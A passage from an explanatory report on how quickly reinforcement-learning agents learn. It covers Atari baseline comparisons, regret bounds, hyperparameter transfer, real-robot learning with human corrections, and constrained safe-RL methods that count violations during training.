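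Which agent leads early also depends on the measure. Double Q-learning and C51 have slightly higher means than the duelling network, but the difference is about the same as the standard error of 0.02. The duelling network does tolerably in more games, while C51 gets much of its average from a few. All seven agents play badly, and even the duelling network gets less than a quarter of the way from random play to the human score in a typical game.

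Korkmaz attributes the newer agents' slow start to their capacity. If two actions have nearly equal average returns, a small error in the estimated distribution can reverse their order, and learning a distribution over k fixed values to within an error of ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples. With 51 values and an error of 0.1, that is about 5,000 samples for each action in each state. But an agent may still rank two averages correctly when it estimates the distributions poorly. The explanation also fits poorly with the results in Korkmaz's own table, where C51 and QRDQN beat plain DQN on all three measures despite having more to learn. The duelling network may have a separate advantage, because each update improves an estimate of the state's value that all the actions share.

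### The 82 percent gain

Korkmaz's main example of a misleading baseline is DrQ, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) introduced in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. DrQ shifts each stored screen by up to four pixels in a random direction whenever the network trains on it, which makes exact images harder to memorise. Its Atari version adds this to a duelling network. According to Korkmaz, the 2021 conference version reported a gain of 82 percent over data-efficient Rainbow, a version of Rainbow that van Hasselt and colleagues retuned for short training. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over the duelling network alone at 11 percent. The duelling network scores 15 percent higher than DrQ did when Agarwal and colleagues reran it.

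Korkmaz's further claim that the DrQ team never compared their agent with its underlying algorithm is wrong, at least for the 2020 version. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a baseline, Efficient DQN, which has the duelling network, double Q-learning and ten-step targets but no image shifts. Its median score was 0.058, against 0.268 for DrQ. Korkmaz reports using DrQ's exact settings and gets 0.230 from a duelling network, about four times Efficient DQN's score. The agents or the code must differ somehow, and the 11 percent figure is uncertain until someone finds out how.

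The same DrQ score is 362 percent higher than Efficient DQN's, 66 percent higher than data-efficient Rainbow's (in the 2020 version's scores) and 16 percent higher than that of Korkmaz's duelling network. The gap between DrQ and the duelling network, 0.038, is about as large as the bias that Agarwal and colleagues found in medians from five runs. Korkmaz is right that how impressive a gain looks depends on the baseline, but these numbers don't show that the image shifts are worthless.

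### Why a small model can win early

Korkmaz's theoretical argument starts from a result that Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. It concerns agents that compute each Q-value as a weighted sum of d features of the state and action, where d is the size of the model. A second number, I, measures how badly the model fits the problem. Any Q-function the model can represent produces a set of Q-learning targets, and I is the largest error that can remain after fitting the model to those targets as closely as possible. If I is zero, the model can always represent its own targets.

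Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the regret after K episodes grows as

d·√K + √d·I·K

The first term is the reward lost while learning d weights from noisy experience. It averages d/√K per episode over K episodes, so it shrinks as K grows. The second term is the reward lost because the model cannot represent the right answer, and it stays at √d·I per episode however large K gets. Zanette and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

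Compare a small, crude model (d = 10, I = 0.1) with a large, accurate one (d = 100, I = 0.001):

| Episodes | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 3,162 ≈ 4,200 | 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 |
| 86,000 | 2,900 + 27,200 ≈ 30,100 | 29,300 + 900 ≈ 30,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 316,000 ≈ 326,000 | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 |

The small model has less than half the large model's regret after 10,000 episodes but three times as much after a million. If the formula gives the actual loss, the large model plays better from about episode 21,600. Like agent B in the cooling-plant example, it still has to make up what it lost while learning, which takes it another 64,000 episodes.

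The crossing point depends heavily on I. If the small model's I were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the totals would not cross until about 17 million episodes. The owner of a real system doesn't know I, so they can't use the formula to work out whether a given budget falls before or after the crossing.

Korkmaz's theorem generalizes the reversal. For any ε > 0, it compares a model with d features to a smaller one with d^(1−ε/2). For some values of I, the smaller model has the better guarantee below d^(2+ε) episodes, and the larger one has it above d^(2+4ε). With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the smaller model has about 32 features. Its guarantee is better below 100,000 episodes, and the larger model's is better above 100 million. The theorem doesn't establish which is better in between.

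### How far the theorem applies to deep networks

The theorem assumes fixed features, but a deep network learns its own. Nobody runs the algorithm behind the guarantee on Atari, and Zanette and colleagues left open whether it can run in a reasonable time.

The theorem also compares worst cases, and the hardest problem for the small model need not be the hardest for the large one. The theorem is weakest at the very start of training, because its lower bound holds only after roughly (d × steps per episode)² episodes, which is a million for 100 features and ten-step episodes. So it shows that rankings can reverse and gives a plausible reason, but it can't show that this reason explains the reversal in Korkmaz's Atari experiment.

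Experiments on deep networks support a weaker version of the idea: a large network is a handicap on a short run mainly when it has no protection against overfitting the small amount of data it has. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC from camera images with five image encoders that had between 220,000 and 2.4 million weights. The larger the encoder, the worse the agent did. With the random shifts added, all five did about equally well. BBF, which has more protection against overfitting, even improved as its network grew.

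The trade-off takes another form when the limit is computation. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, treat the training budget as

computation = cost of the model per frame × number of frames

so a larger model has to learn from fewer frames. They trained A2C, an actor-critic method, on the video game Starpilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. In both, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.44 power of the computation. With a hundred times more computation, the best choice is a model about 7.6 times as large that sees about 13.2 times as many frames. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) had already found a power law of this kind.

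In Craftax, though, the larger of two models was ahead at a budget of 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, behind at three times that, and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the game itself caused this. Agents first learn to fight enemies, then learn to reach the dungeon, which gives more reward, and stop fighting on the way. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so for a while the smaller model gains more from its extra frames. The achievements the agents unlocked fit this explanation. A researcher who compared the two models at only one of these budgets could have concluded that either was better, depending on the budget.

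### How often the order changes

The size of an early lead is not a reliable guide to whether it will last. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares an agent called RCRL with a Rainbow baseline on five Atari games, at 100,000 steps and again at 1.5 million:

| Game | Baseline, 100,000 | RCRL, 100,000 | Baseline, 1.5 million | RCRL, 1.5 million |
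|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 814 | 854 | 1,721 | 1,824 |
| Amidar | 154 | 158 | 399 | 455 |
| Assault | 576 | 570 | 573 | 758 |
| Asterix | 697 | 799 | 1,370 | 1,307 |
| Bank Heist | 96 | 107 | 257 | 551 |

RCRL scores higher than the baseline in four of the five games at both budgets. But the method that led early ended up behind in Assault, where the early gap was 1 percent, and in Asterix, where it was 15 percent. In Bank Heist, RCRL's early lead of 12 percent grew until its score was more than double the baseline's.

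An agent that leads early can also stay ahead while its lead shrinks. DrQ beat CURL, another agent that learns from images, on each of six simulated control tasks after both 100,000 and 500,000 steps, but its average lead fell from 136 points out of 1,000 to 48. The lead shrank partly because both agents were close to the maximum score on most of the tasks by 500,000 steps.

The RCRL comparison stopped at 1.5 million steps and DrQ's at 500,000, so neither bears on what happens in a run of 50 million.

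Short trials are a less reliable way to choose between methods when their learning curves cross. Successive halving, a common procedure, trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, gives the survivors a larger budget, and repeats. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from supervised learning, includes a test of this procedure on two groups of methods. It nearly always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed, where the chosen models were noticeably worse. In the cooling-plant example, a cut at one million steps would drop agent B, which ends up best.

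### Settings chosen on short runs

The ranking of an algorithm's settings can change in the same way. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) varied 12 settings of data-efficient Rainbow and a version of DrQ in about 108,000 training runs for *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They compared results at 100,000 steps with those at 10 million steps (40 million frames).

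To measure how well a setting carries over, they rank its possible values at each budget and see how far each value moves in the ranking. Suppose a setting has three values, ranked 1, 2, 3 on the short run and 3, 2, 1 on the long one. The values move by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing each move by the largest possible move, 2, and averaging gives 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changed.

The best values at 100,000 steps mostly did not carry over to longer training. Retuning mattered most for the number of steps between updates and, more surprisingly, for Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser meant mainly to prevent division by zero. Settings carried over better between the two agents. This weakens one objection to Korkmaz's experiment, that all seven agents used settings from a single earlier paper. However, the two agents that Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared are closely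 related, and even they sometimes differed strongly.

Settings transferred worst between games. In Kangaroo, the ranking of batch sizes was nearly the reverse of that in Gopher. This is probably a bigger problem for a plant's owner than the budget, because controlling a chiller is unlike playing any Atari game.

In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tuned DQN's settings on the first 100,000 steps of a 10-million-step run, then kept those settings for the rest of the run. Performance collapsed after the tuning period in a ball-catching game whose inputs changed every 10,000 steps. It also collapsed in a pole-balancing task that never changed, so a changing environment can't be the whole cause. The collapse happened whether they chose the settings by area under the learning curve, by the latest scores or by the worst run.

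Tuning on only the start of a run favours high learning rates. In the catching game, tuning on the first 1 percent of the run selected a rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole run selected 0.0001. The higher rate helps an agent learn quickly at first but does harm later. Several methods for keeping a network able to learn helped when tuning was short, including layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. These methods are among the better candidates for an agent that must perform well both early and late in a run.

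### Predicting from several short runs

Copying the best settings from one short run fails, but the trend across several short runs can be informative. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied three algorithms on simulated control and found that the steps needed to reach a given score follow

steps = minimum + (β/σ)^α

where σ is the replay ratio and the other quantities come from fitting the results of small runs. With invented but convenient numbers, a minimum of 100,000, β = 10¹⁰ and α = 0.5, the trade looks like this:

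| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Network updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 16 | 125,000 | 2,000,000 |

Doing ten times as many updates saves 75,000 steps here, and no amount of computation reduces the number of steps below 100,000. Rybkin and colleagues define a single budget that adds computation to a weighted count of steps, and find that the best replay ratio falls as that budget grows. A high ratio therefore suits short runs, or systems where steps are very expensive.

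Zheng and colleagues did something similar with batch size and learning rate. They fitted trends on small budgets and used them to predict settings for a budget ten times larger than any in the fit. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot, against 32.3 for the best settings they found by search, and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax. The method needs a great many trial runs, and by their own formula even the smallest budgets used to fit the model-size trend are tens of millions of frames. It suits a simulator but hasn't been shown to work inside the first million steps.

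### Choosing an agent for a fixed budget

The owner of a system should read published comparisons made at a number of steps the system can supply. A cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes will never supply the 50 million steps behind the 200-million-frame rankings, so its owner can ignore them and should choose by scores at 100,000 steps or fewer. The plant has plenty of time to compute between decisions, so a high replay ratio makes sense, and so does a large network if it has protection against overfitting.

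A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 58 days to complete 50 million steps. If it will keep learning for months and its early failures do little harm, the agent that scores best on Atari 100k may be the wrong choice. The developer should test the candidate agents for as many steps as the robot will train, in a simulator if there is one, and should hesitate to drop a candidate whose learning curve is still rising.

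The choice is hardest when the owner doesn't know how long the agent will run. The experiments by Mesbahi and colleagues suggest using a lower learning rate than the one that works best in a short trial, and adding something like layer normalisation, even if early performance is slightly worse.

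## How quickly do agents learn on physical robots?

Physical robots have taken from 15 minutes to a working day to learn narrow tasks, such as walking forward or plugging in a connector. Most needed fewer than 100,000 steps, at 2 to 50 decisions a second.

Nearly all of these results depend on help that an Atari agent does not get. A person may demonstrate the task beforehand, take control when the robot goes wrong, or put the objects back after each attempt. Papers differ in how much of that help they count.

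### Walking in 20 minutes

Before 2022, researchers trained most walking robots in simulators because practice on the real machine seemed too slow. One project used 1.2 billion simulated steps, about four and a half months of experience, to train a controller for the A1, a four-legged robot. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught an A1 to walk on real ground in 20 minutes, or about 20,000 steps. It learned on an indoor floor, grass, mulch and a hiking trail. A cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes would take about ten weeks to collect as many steps.

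Smith and colleagues used SAC with layer normalisation and many more critic updates per step than usual. Earlier teams had updated the network between attempts, or in a separate process that lagged behind the robot. Smith's team wrote code fast enough to run the updates on a laptop after every step, at 20 steps a second.

"A Walk in the Park" attributes its results to the set-up of the task at least as much as to the algorithm. The network chose target angles for the robot's 12 joints, but only within a narrow range around a standing pose, and simulated tests confirmed that this limit was crucial. The reward was highest when the robot's forward speed was in a target range, with a small penalty for turning. The robot estimated its speed from onboard sensors, so it could compute the reward outdoors. When it fell, a separate learned policy got it back on its feet.

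*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a world-model agent on the same type of robot. The robot started on its back and had no recovery policy.

| Time | What the robot had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | To roll off its back and land on its feet |
| 25 minutes | To stand up |
| 1 hour (72,000 steps) | To move forward at the target speed, in a gait like a series of hops |
| 10 minutes more | To withstand light pushes, and to get up quickly after hard ones |

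The robot earned reward first for being upright, then also for the right joint angles, and finally for moving forward. In the same hour, SAC learned to roll over but not to stand. The comparison shows only one run of each agent, so luck may explain part of the gap.

The same agent took much longer to learn to move balls from one bin to another with a robot arm and a camera. It earned rewards only when it grasped or released a ball. The arm made almost no progress for two hours, but within eight hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute. At two decisions a second, eight hours is about 58,000 steps, fewer than the walking robot took in one hour.

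### Demonstrations, rewards and resets

By early 2024, robot arms could learn some tasks much faster. *SERL* (2024), which presents a software package for training robots, reports an average of 25 to 50 minutes per policy for inserting a circuit board, routing a cable and moving objects. These tasks differ from the ball task, so the times do not measure how much better the method is, but it should be faster for clear reasons.

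A robot that has never succeeded has no reward to learn from, which is why the arm in the ball task stalled for two hours. SERL's learning method, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from human demonstrations and half from the robot's own replayed experience, so the network trains on successes from the start.

The robot also needs a way to detect success because, unlike a game, a physical task such as inserting a plug into a socket has no built-in score. SERL provides tools for learning a reward, while other teams write rules by hand. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) reward a candy-scooping robot by counting candy-coloured pixels in the raised spoon and checking that the number drops over the right container. Their success detectors were right more than 95 percent of the time.

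Finally, something has to put the robot and the objects back after every attempt. SERL automates some of these resets, but when a person does them, they take time without adding to the step count. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 minutes of experiment to collect 5 minutes of data on the critical part of plugging in an Ethernet cable. Twenty minutes of robot data can therefore require a session several times as long.

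### Human corrections during learning

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which adds a person who watches the robot learn. Training starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations. When the robot is about to fail, the person takes over with a hand-held controller, corrects the arm's movement and lets the agent resume. The agent learns from the demonstrations, these corrections and its own attempts. Because it learns from rewards rather than only copying the person, it can outperform them.

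Corrections save steps because they show the robot how to escape from situations that the demonstrations never reached. They also make "steps to competence" ambiguous. Suppose a person intervenes in 60 of a robot's first 100 attempts, all 60 succeed, and the robot succeeds alone in 10 of the other 40. The learning curve shows 70 percent success, but without help the robot would have succeeded in about 10 percent of its attempts.

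A useful report gives both the robot's success rate without help and the share of time a person was in control. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tests a newer correction method on five tasks, measures autonomous success and human intervention separately.

The assisted success rate also matters to an owner, because it describes the service customers get while the robot learns. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) had robots insert a marker into a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and route a cable. With an operator ready to step in, 98 percent of 1,009 training attempts succeeded, and no round of training fell below 90 percent. After one round of corrections, the robot could insert the marker without help in only 38 percent of tests. An operator can keep early performance close to that of an existing controller, but must watch every attempt.

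Some newer methods try to use less of the operator's time. Ankile and colleagues found that 95 percent of one policy's failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so their method starts many attempts where the robot has just failed. It also trains a critic on all attempts, including failures. For the same number of attempts, the final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with ordinary corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person's corrections with automatic ones based on a single recorded demonstration. Its comparison with HIL-SERL uses a time to threshold, the training time needed to succeed 50 times out of 50.

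A robot that learns to insert a plug in half an hour may have learned to do it only from a narrow range of starting positions. In simulation, Ankile and colleagues trained HIL-SERL to fit a square nut onto a peg. It succeeded 94 percent of the time when the nut started in a small area and the peg's position was fixed, but only 2 percent of the time when both could start in a wider range of places. They note that the best results from fast robot learning come from tasks where objects start within a few centimetres of the same spot.

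### Learning from imagined variations

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help agents learn more from each real attempt. The system slightly changes the robot's actions in a recorded attempt, and a video model predicts what the cameras would have seen. Another network judges whether the imagined attempt succeeded. The agent trains on both real and imagined attempts, with the imagined share capped at 30 percent and kept low while the policy is still uncertain.

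WorldSample was compared with HIL-SERL on five tasks using one robot arm. Both methods used 20 demonstrations and human corrections. Each cell gives HIL-SERL's result, then WorldSample's.

| Task | Success rate | Training time (minutes) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a toaster button | 84% → 95% | 30 → 24 | 15,000 → 8,000 |
| Inserting a block | 63% → 95% | 60 → 30 | 40,000 → 10,000 |
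| Sorting | 66% → 95% | 75 → 50 | 52,000 → 20,000 |
| Pick and place | 55% → 84% | 110 → 100 | 78,000 → 36,000 |
| Assembly | 10% → 42% | 140 → 120 | 96,000 → 40,000 |
| Average | 56% → 82% | 83 → 64 | 56,000 → 23,000 |

The steps here are probably network updates, not decisions by the robot. Xue and colleagues say the 59 percent cut in steps reduces computation and the 23 percent cut in time reduces physical interaction, although their appendix also calls the steps physical. Time is therefore the safer measure of how much physical interaction the robot needed. It halved for inserting a block but fell by only 9 percent for pick and place and 14 percent for assembly. Those two tasks improved mainly in success rate, and the arm still failed at assembly more than half the time.

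The robot's failures were useful for training the video model because demonstrations show little of what happens when a movement goes wrong. On a standard measure of image accuracy, the model's predictions improved from 8.5 to 10.3 decibels after training on demonstrations, and reached 29.7 once the robot's own attempts were added.

### A soccer robot scored by area under the curve

*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues, October 2026) describes training a small humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal. The robot relied on its own sensors and often lost sight of the ball, so the method keeps a learned estimate of where the ball is while it is out of view. The paper compares this method with three others given the same 50 demonstrations: an agent with an ordinary memory, an agent with no memory, and imitation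 of the demonstrations.

| Method | Real robot: goals in training | Real robot: test goals scored within 4 minutes | Simulation: average success over first 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive memory | 9 | 5 of 5 | 59.7% |
| Ordinary memory | 4 | 4 of 5 | 47.3% |
| No memory | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0.6% |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 of 5 | 3.9% |

The last column gives the normalised area under the curve, measured entirely in simulation by testing frozen policies and averaging over five training runs per method. The predictive memory leads by 12.5 points, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 21.5, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The ordinary memory was ahead at 10,000 steps, and the two were about level at 100,000. The predictive memory's advantage therefore came in the middle of training, and a single test at either point would have missed it.

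There is much less evidence from the real robot. Gao and colleagues appear to have trained each method once, for up to 7,000 steps. The predictive-memory robot scored its first goal after 10 minutes and the ordinary-memory robot after 20. When the ordinary-memory run ended at 40 minutes, that robot had scored four goals and the predictive-memory robot five. The predictive-memory run continued to 62 minutes. If both runs used all 7,000 steps, as the published table lists, predictive memory was far better per step but only slightly better per minute. At the planned 30 decisions a second, 7,000 steps would take less than four minutes, so resets, pauses or slower control took up most of each session.

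### Physical Atari

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick. A camera watches a small screen showing the game, and three motors move the stick and press the button. Patterns beside the picture show when the agent has gained or lost a reward. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

Here the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action, whereas the emulator in the usual Atari benchmark waits. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, which is roughly ten frames of the game and close to a human reaction time. That delay doesn't include the time the network takes to choose an action.

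The team trained an agent on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, with four or five runs per game and the same settings throughout. Each run lasted 600,000 camera frames, or about five and a half hours. The agent chose a new action every two frames, so a run was about 300,000 decisions, three times the Atari 100k budget. The agent used a replay buffer and Q-learning targets that include several real rewards, without demonstrations or a simulator.

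The score was the average reward since the first step:

average reward at step t = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t) / t

This is the online area under the curve, averaged over steps. An agent that earns nothing for the first half of a run and one point a second for the second half finishes with an average of 0.5, although by then it is earning 1. An agent can raise its score only slowly after a bad start.

The agent learned in all six games, and its runs were consistent. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The screen patterns encode rewards only as plus or minus one, so the results count scoring events rather than game points and can't be converted to human-normalised scores or compared with the Atari 100k results. The team did not run another agent for comparison.

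Much of the work went into keeping the hardware running. In early versions, the motors' plastic gears wore out, and jerky movements wore out the joystick. Javed and colleagues switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when its current gets too high. A game restarts itself and has no objects to put back, so this robot avoids the resets that take up much of the time with robot arms.

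They then tested whether a policy learned on one robot works on another. They trained policies for six hours and ran each one on its own robot and on an identically built robot with a different joystick. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, particularly in those that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept just missing the ball. In the two games where they let the agent continue learning on the new robot, its performance improved.

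A policy copied from one robot to another of the same design may start below the level it reached on the first, and may need to keep learning to catch up. A simulator could differ from the real robot more than two robots of the same design differ from each other.

### Starting from a pretrained general model

A robot can also start with a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on recordings of many robot tasks. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It can often do part of a new task before any practice on it, but not reliably enough to be useful.

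Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve one of these models on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and hitting a pool ball into a pocket. After training on demonstrations, the model succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 trials. After an average of 19.1 more minutes of robot data, it succeeded in all 30 trials on every task. When the model was instead trained to imitate human corrections, without rewards, it averaged only 22.1 successes. With 30 trials per task, the true failure rate on any one task could still be nearly 10 percent.

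In four of these tasks, which had wide ranges of starting positions, HIL-SERL averaged 5.5 out of 30 because its small network had to learn from scratch. With more practice, it improved from 0 to 27 on picking up a cube and from 1 to 13 on the pool shot. The pretrained model seems to help most when the robot must handle many starting positions.

Xu and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, left the large model frozen and trained a small network to adjust its movements. They used the small network only for the hardest few seconds of each task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, the robot did this part up to three times faster. In one screw-driving test, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 percent. On the Ethernet task, half of the robot's insertions were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

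HIL-SERL failed to learn that task. The robot acted 50 times a second and received a reward only at the end, so the value of success had to propagate back through hundreds of decisions. Xu and colleagues' network chose ten actions at a time, which cut the number of decisions tenfold.

Both teams limit how far the learning policy can move from the pretrained one, as do several other methods for preventing a drop in performance after pretraining. Both also rely on human work that is not counted in the minutes of robot time. Xu and colleagues collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task. Dong and colleagues needed a person to reset the scene between attempts, and they trained on two data-centre graphics processors.

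General-purpose language models may offer a starting point without any robot training. In January 2026, Wu and colleagues trained four robots from one demonstration each, and the trained agents succeeded in all ten trials of every task. They also tried ChatGPT-5.2 on the same tasks with no practice. It succeeded in 10 percent of attempts each at pushing a cube and driving a ball into a goal, and never got a four-legged or humanoid robot around obstacles. Newer language models may do better. Where one can already do part of a task, a fair test of a new learning agent should compare its early performance with the language model's as well as with random control.

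## Does learning faster mean failing less?

An agent that learns in fewer steps does not necessarily fail less often along the way. The number of failures during learning is roughly

failures = steps needed to become competent × failures per step

and a method that lowers the first number can raise the second. Suppose one robot learns a task cautiously and another explores more boldly:

| | Steps to competence | Failures per 1,000 steps | Total failures |
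|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot | 100,000 | 2 | 200 |
| Bold robot | 50,000 | 6 | 300 |

The bold robot halves the steps but triples the failure rate, so it has 100 more failures in total. It would have failed fewer times only if its failure rate had less than doubled. In practice the rate changes during training, so the total is the sum of the failure rates at each step.

Whether faster learning means fewer failures probably depends on what makes it faster. Extra network updates between steps don't necessarily make a robot take more risks, so they may cut failures about as much as they cut steps. But a bonus for trying neglected actions speeds up learning by sending the agent into unfamiliar situations, where failures are more likely.

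### Constraint cost

A developer could subtract points from the reward for each failure, but the agent can still score higher by failing more often. If a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses 1 point per collision, it gains 8 points by colliding twice to deliver one more parcel.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two separate scores. Alongside the reward, the agent receives a constraint cost, such as 1 for every step on which a robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that solves

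maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. The usual approach, called the Lagrangian method, maximises

R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

and adjusts the weight λ as training goes on. If a policy earns 100 with a cost of 40 against a limit of 25, and λ is 2, it scores 100 − 2 × 15 = 70. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because the weight responds only after the agent has gone over the limit, this method tends to produce violations early in training, even if the final policy obeys the limit.

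In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed that researchers count violations of each constraint separately, both during and after training. A single total would not show whether a plant had overheated five times or had overheated once and exceeded its pressure limit four times. They also note that logs from working systems rarely contain violations, and that operators often take safety limits for granted and never write them down. An agent that trains on logs may therefore have little chance to learn what a violation looks like.

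### The fastest learner in CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured learning speed and violations in the same training runs. Its eight simulated tasks include steering past hazards to a goal and making a humanoid walk without exceeding a speed limit. Each method trained ten times on each task, for 500 million steps a run, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

Subtracting the cost from the reward worked poorly. Across three difficulty levels of the eight tasks, PPO's final policies stayed within the limit in 50 percent of cases with this method and in 96 percent with the Lagrangian method, though the Lagrangian policies rarely earned high rewards.

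For the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also report reward efficiency, which is the area under the reward curve divided by the best final reward of any constrained method. Their measure of violations during training is

cumulative violation = average over training of max(cost − d, 0) / d

With a cost limit of 25, a policy whose cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second has a cumulative violation of 0.5, because it exceeds the limit by 100% for half the time. Staying below the limit in the second half does not reduce the violation.

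Of the four methods in this comparison, P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks, counting ties. No method broke the limit on two of those tasks, so P3O was strictly the worst on at most five. On the humanoid speed task, it exceeded the limit by more than 100 percent on average.

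Among the other methods, learning speed and violations didn't always go together. Two versions of the Lagrangian method had similar efficiency, 0.51 and 0.48, but the slightly slower one, which adjusts λ more smoothly, violated the limit less on every task where either version violated it. A fourth method, FOCOPS, was the only one to stay within the limit throughout training on the humanoid speed task, but it barely learned to walk. An agent that doesn't move can't exceed a speed limit, so a low violation count means little unless the reward is also reported.

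Three of the four methods exceeded the limit on that task during training, but all four were within it at the end, so a table of final scores would have shown no difference in safety.

The first million steps make up only 0.2 percent of each run and hardly affect either measure. CRAX is therefore good evidence that the fastest learner can also be the least safe, but weak evidence about which method would be safest early in training.

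### When violations happen

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted violations directly. Their method, KBSE, learns a barrier function B alongside the policy. B is low at the starting state, high in unsafe states, and rises by only a small amount per step on average. If B starts at η, is at least ν in every unsafe state and rises by at most c a step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

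(η + c·T) / ν

With η = 1, c = 0.01, T = 1,000 and ν = 100, that is 11 percent. When KBSE predicts that an action will lead to an unsafe state, it substitutes the nearest action it predicts to be safe.

| Task | Violations during training | Share of training by which 90% had happened | Guaranteed chance of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 24 | 7% | 97% |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 87% |
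| Two-legged walker | 7,289 | 27% | 92% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 105,113 | 53% | 73% |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 96% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 64% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 342 | 82% | 57% |

If violations were spread evenly over training, 90 percent would occur in the first 90 percent of it. On the first three tasks, most violations came at the start, so a shorter learning period would do little to reduce them. On the pendulum and the hill, violations continued almost to the end.

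In tests, the trained ant had a cost of zero and earned about four times as much reward as the best rival, after more than 100,000 violations in training. Majumdar and colleagues did not count the rivals' training violations, so the results don't show whether KBSE fails less than its rivals while learning.

### Keeping every policy within the limit

Most constrained methods are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training. A smaller group is designed to keep every policy the agent uses during training within the safety limit, which requires starting from a safe policy.

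*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents a method that moves from one safe policy to another in small steps. It runs the current policy for a number of episodes, estimates its cost and how that cost would change with the network's weights, then takes the most useful step that keeps the estimated cost under the limit. With enough episodes per update, the next policy is safe at any confidence level the user chooses.

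A single update can require many episodes. Suppose the cost of a step is at most 1 in size, the discount factor is 0.99, and the owner wants to estimate a policy's total cost to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. The paper's bound then requires about 2,400 episodes, or 2.4 million steps if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer episodes might be enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

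A learned model of the system can save many of those steps. In Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts with a rough model and a known bound on how wrong it can be. The method, SBSRL, then works as follows:

1. Draw a set of possible versions of the system, all consistent with the rough model.
2. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is below the limit, with a safety margin, in every one of those versions.
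3. If that policy would teach the agent too little, require one that visits less familiar situations but still passes the cost test.
4. Run the policy for an episode, and use the data to narrow the set of versions.

The reasoning is that a policy that is safe in every version is safe in reality if at least one version is close to the real system. If each random version has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, 298 versions give a 95 percent chance that at least one is.

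On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that checked the limit only in the average model exceeded it. On one of the tasks, SBSRL also learned faster than an earlier safe method that spends its first few episodes only exploring. Vignola and colleagues then ran a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres, starting from recorded drives. It improved on the starting policy and kept the collision penalty within the limit. However, the mathematical guarantee covers a simpler kind of model than the networks on the car.

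### Rare, expensive episodes

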